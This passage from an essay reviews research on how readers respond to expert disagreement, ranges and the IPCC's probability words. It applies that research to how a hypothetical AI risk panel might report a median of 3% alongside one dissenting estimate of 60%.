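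In 82% to 84% of choices, participants preferred the pair of experts who agreed on one number. When that pair wasn't an option, 65% of choices favored two experts who both gave the same vague range over two who gave different precise numbers spanning that range. Psychologists call this preference conflict aversion.

The 65% fell to 57% when participants saw a table with each expert's verdict on every artwork. A panel might get a similar benefit from showing where its members disagree. The choices were hypothetical, though, and participants earned nothing for choosing well.

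People may also mind conflicting information less when they have nothing to compare it with, and readers of a panel's report see only one version of the report. In *Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information*, participants treated conflicting and vague information alike when the alternative was a small but certain reward. They strongly avoided conflicting information only when they had to choose between a conflicting and a vague description of the same lottery.

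Whether the outcome is good or bad also matters. In two of three studies in *Conflict aversion* (Smithson, 1999), participants markedly preferred vague agreement to disagreement when the outcome was good, but split nearly evenly when it was bad. AI risk panels mostly estimate bad outcomes, so their readers may not object much to disagreement. But participants found conflicting sources less credible whether the outcome was good or bad. Smithson suggests that conflict makes people suspicious of the sources and forces people to disagree with at least one source.

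### Ranges and trust

Showing uncertainty as a range damages trust much less. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) ran four online experiments with 4,249 participants. Some participants read a figure alone, such as the number of unemployed people in the United Kingdom. Others also saw a range, or a statement that the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

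On average, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and left trust in its source almost unchanged. The sentence lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations and trust in the source by 0.21. The researchers suggest that readers don't take a range as a sign of incompetence because it seems precise enough.

In an experiment on a live BBC News article, 1,531 readers saw one of three versions of the unemployment rate: "3.9%", "an estimated 3.9%", or 3.9% with "between 3.7% and 4.1%" added. Readers who saw the range thought the figure slightly less certain, but they trusted it and the statisticians about as much as the other readers did. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found much the same with COVID-19 statistics and 10,519 participants.

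These averages may hide differences between readers. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* cites research in which 25% to 49% of participants took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

Readers may not notice how wide a range is, which is more worrying for panels. In one of the online experiments, van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range around the unemployment figure, with no significant effect on how uncertain people thought the figure was. Even the doubled range extended only about 10% either side of the estimate, so readers might well react differently to a range from 2% to 60%.

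All of these ranges described a present fact and came from a single source. An expert panel's range often exists because its members disagree about the future. The results on trust therefore apply better to a panel that agrees on a range than to one that is split.

### Scientific dissent and support for policy

In *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy*, Aklin and Urpelainen (2014) tested open disagreement more directly. In a survey experiment, they varied scientists' apparent certainty and found that even modest dissent lowered public support for environmental policy. In *Support for climate policy and societal action are linked to perceptions*, Ding, Maibach and colleagues likewise found that believing scientists disagree about global warming correlates with lower support for climate policy.

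This finding is hard to apply to a panel whose dissenter is the one giving the warning. In environmental debates, the majority usually warns of a danger and the dissenters doubt it. If dissent makes readers doubt the majority's view, printing the hypothetical panel's 60% estimate should make them more worried. But dissent may instead make readers want to wait until the experts agree, in which case printing the estimate should make them less willing to act. Either reaction would lower support for environmental policy, so the finding can't show which one to expect from readers of an AI report.

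Learning that a few scientists disagree could be a good reason to oppose a policy that costs nearly as much as the damage it might prevent. If the policy costs far less than that damage, the disagreement shouldn't normally change the decision, so a large fall in support would suggest that readers were overreacting.

Readers take some account of who is dissenting. In *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, participants read a scientific claim, then a statement from a source who disagreed with it. They trusted the original scientist more when the dissenter lacked relevant expertise. A dissenter's vested interest affected students' belief in the claim but made little difference to the other groups. A panel that publishes an anonymous dissenter's financial interests may therefore have to explain why those interests matter.

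### The IPCC's words for probability

Many joint assessments describe probabilities in words, which readers can interpret in very different ways. The IPCC tries to prevent this by giving its words fixed meanings. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines "virtually certain" as a probability of 99% to 100%, "very likely" as 90% to 100%, "likely" as 66% to 100% and "about as likely as not" as 33% to 66%. "Unlikely" means 0% to 33%, "very unlikely" 0% to 10% and "exceptionally unlikely" 0% to 1%.

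On this scale, four members of the hypothetical panel consider the event very unlikely, and the fifth considers it about as likely as not. The panel's median of 3% is "very unlikely", while its mean of 14.6% is only "unlikely", so the choice between median and mean can change the reported word as well as the number.

The IPCC has a separate scale for confidence, with five levels from "very low" to "very high". Authors choose a level by judging the evidence (limited, medium or robust) and the experts' agreement (low, medium or high). The level isn't a probability, so authors can have high confidence that an outcome is unlikely. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, they report those two ratings instead of a confidence level.

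Reporting evidence and agreement separately is useful for a divided panel because readers who see "limited evidence, low agreement" at least know that the experts disagree. A single confidence level can hide that disagreement, since "medium confidence" might describe experts who agree based on thin evidence or experts who disagree about plentiful evidence. Mastrandrea and colleagues want authors to explain their judgment in the chapter, but someone who reads only a summary won't see the explanation.

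The note also asks authors to consider writing down their own assessments before any group discussion, and to report unlikely but severe outcomes. *Confident, likely, or both?*, a study of three later IPCC reports, points out that the framework had not changed since 2010, despite criticism that authors applied it inconsistently.

### How readers interpret "likely" and "unlikely"

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers understand the IPCC's probability words as intended. They asked 223 volunteers to read 13 sentences, most taken directly from the IPCC's 2007 report, and estimate the probability the IPCC's authors had in mind. Some saw only the words, some could also open the IPCC's table of definitions, and others saw a numerical range beside the word in every sentence.

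| Phrase | IPCC meaning | Median reading without numbers in the sentence | Median reading with numbers in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

The typical reader gave "unlikely" and "very unlikely" the same probability when the sentence included no numbers. Access to the table of definitions helped only a little. Numbers in the sentence helped more, but the share of readings outside the IPCC's definitions fell only from 53% to 41%.

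Readers mostly took such phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than intended. This makes the danger seem smaller when a report calls climate damage "very likely", and would make it seem larger when a report calls an AI catastrophe "very unlikely". A reader could take a median of 3%, reported as "very unlikely", to mean 33%, or 17% if the IPCC's range appeared beside the words. The 33% and 17% figures may be somewhat too high, because one of the three "very unlikely" sentences contained a confusing double negative.

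The pattern holds well beyond one American university. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a later study with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. In all 25 samples, people read the phrases as closer to 50% than the authors intended. Adding numbers to the most extreme phrases roughly doubled the share of correct readings, from 16% to 32% for "very unlikely" and from 19% to 37% for "very likely", but most readings were still wrong.

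Budescu partly blames the definitions, since people ordinarily use "very likely" for probabilities well below 90%. In the Australian and British samples, about 40% of readings matched a set of definitions based on everyday usage, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. Budescu also told Verma, Howgego and Padma that some participants' views on climate change may have affected their answers.

### Readers of AI forecasts

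In a survey of 2,440 American adults, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave each of three groups a different date by which experts expected job-threatening AI (2026, 2030 or 2060) and gave a fourth group no date. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), the dates hardly affected support for policies such as retraining or a universal basic income. Only the 2060 forecast significantly increased worry about losing a job, perhaps because people found it more credible. Each person saw at most one date, so the experiment can't show how people respond when experts disagree.

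*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) covers 89 people who attended a talk and a two-sided conversation at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them. Among the self-described experts, none raised their estimates and 20% lowered them.

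The event may therefore have influenced newcomers most. But the participants had chosen to attend, and a discussion of a book with such a title isn't a neutral presentation of expert opinion. Five minutes of reading barely changed the views of the AI professionals in Field's survey, which fits the pattern among the Harvard experts.

*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which messages about scientific consensus indirectly increased support for AI research by making people think that scientists agreed. The experiments don't show that news of disagreement would reduce support. Results from climate science may not apply to AI either. In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, Walter, Ophir and colleagues found that Americans view AI scientists less favourably than climate scientists,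 though views of AI scientists divide less along political lines.

### Officials and the quality of decisions

The readers who matter most to an AI panel are often officials, and much less is known about them. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports what local policymakers surveyed in 2022 and 2023 thought about AI's likely effects and how to regulate it, but it doesn't test how officials respond to conflicting estimates. Unlike the participants in these experiments, an official can ask the panel questions or have staff check a dissent. Officials may also have political reasons to favor one estimate.

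Measuring how much readers trust an estimate is a poor substitute for measuring how well they decide. Someone who trusts a 3% median less after learning that one panel member said 60% may be reasoning well. Van der Bles and colleagues make a similar point about statistics, arguing that readers who hadn't realised a number was uncertain can reasonably trust it less once they know.

Researchers could directly test how reported disagreement affects decisions by using forecasts whose outcomes are now known. They could show different officials different versions of an old panel result, ask how much they would pay for protection against the event, and compare the losses. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel already has suitable questions. On FrontierMath, for example, some officials could see only the median forecast of 75%, while others also learned that 23% of the experts expected at least 90%. One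 question would prove little, but several dozen could show which version leads to better decisions.

### Three ways to print five estimates

The hypothetical panel could publish only its median: "The panel puts the chance of the event at 3%." Readers will probably see little uncertainty in this figure, as they did in the unemployment figure printed without a range. If a summary replaces 3% with "very unlikely", they may take the phrase to mean a much higher probability. Either way, a regulator who needs a probability above 4% to justify a $4 million safety test cannot tell that the panel was divided over whether the probability is that high.

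The panel could add the range: "The panel's median estimate is 3%, and members' estimates run from 2% to 60%." The trust experiments suggest that if readers treat the range as ordinary uncertainty, they will trust the number slightly less and their trust in the panel will barely change. If they realise the range comes from disagreement, Smithson's results suggest that the panel will lose some credibility. Readers also can't tell from this sentence that four of the five estimates are at or below 5%. Some may settle on the middle of the range, 31%, but the experiments don't show how many would do so when the median is given too.

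The panel could instead give the median and the outlier's reason: "The median estimate is 3%. Four members estimated 2% to 5%. One estimated 60%, because an accident report suggests that the main safeguard often fails." This option probably poses the greatest risk to the panel's credibility because it makes the conflict plain. Readers may also give the dissenter more than a fifth of their attention. Smithson and colleagues cite evidence that people make more pessimistic estimates when sources conflict than when sources are vague. Baillon et al. (2012) found that people give extra weight to sources who express certainty, so a dissenter who wrote "100%" might have even more influence.

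But the regulator can learn what to check before deciding on the $4 million test only from this version. None of these experiments measured whether readers use such a reason well. Rowe and Wright's 1996 experiment is encouraging, since forecasters who read one another's reasons improved most, but those forecasters had already made their own forecasts on the same questions, which an official reading a summary usually hasn't done.
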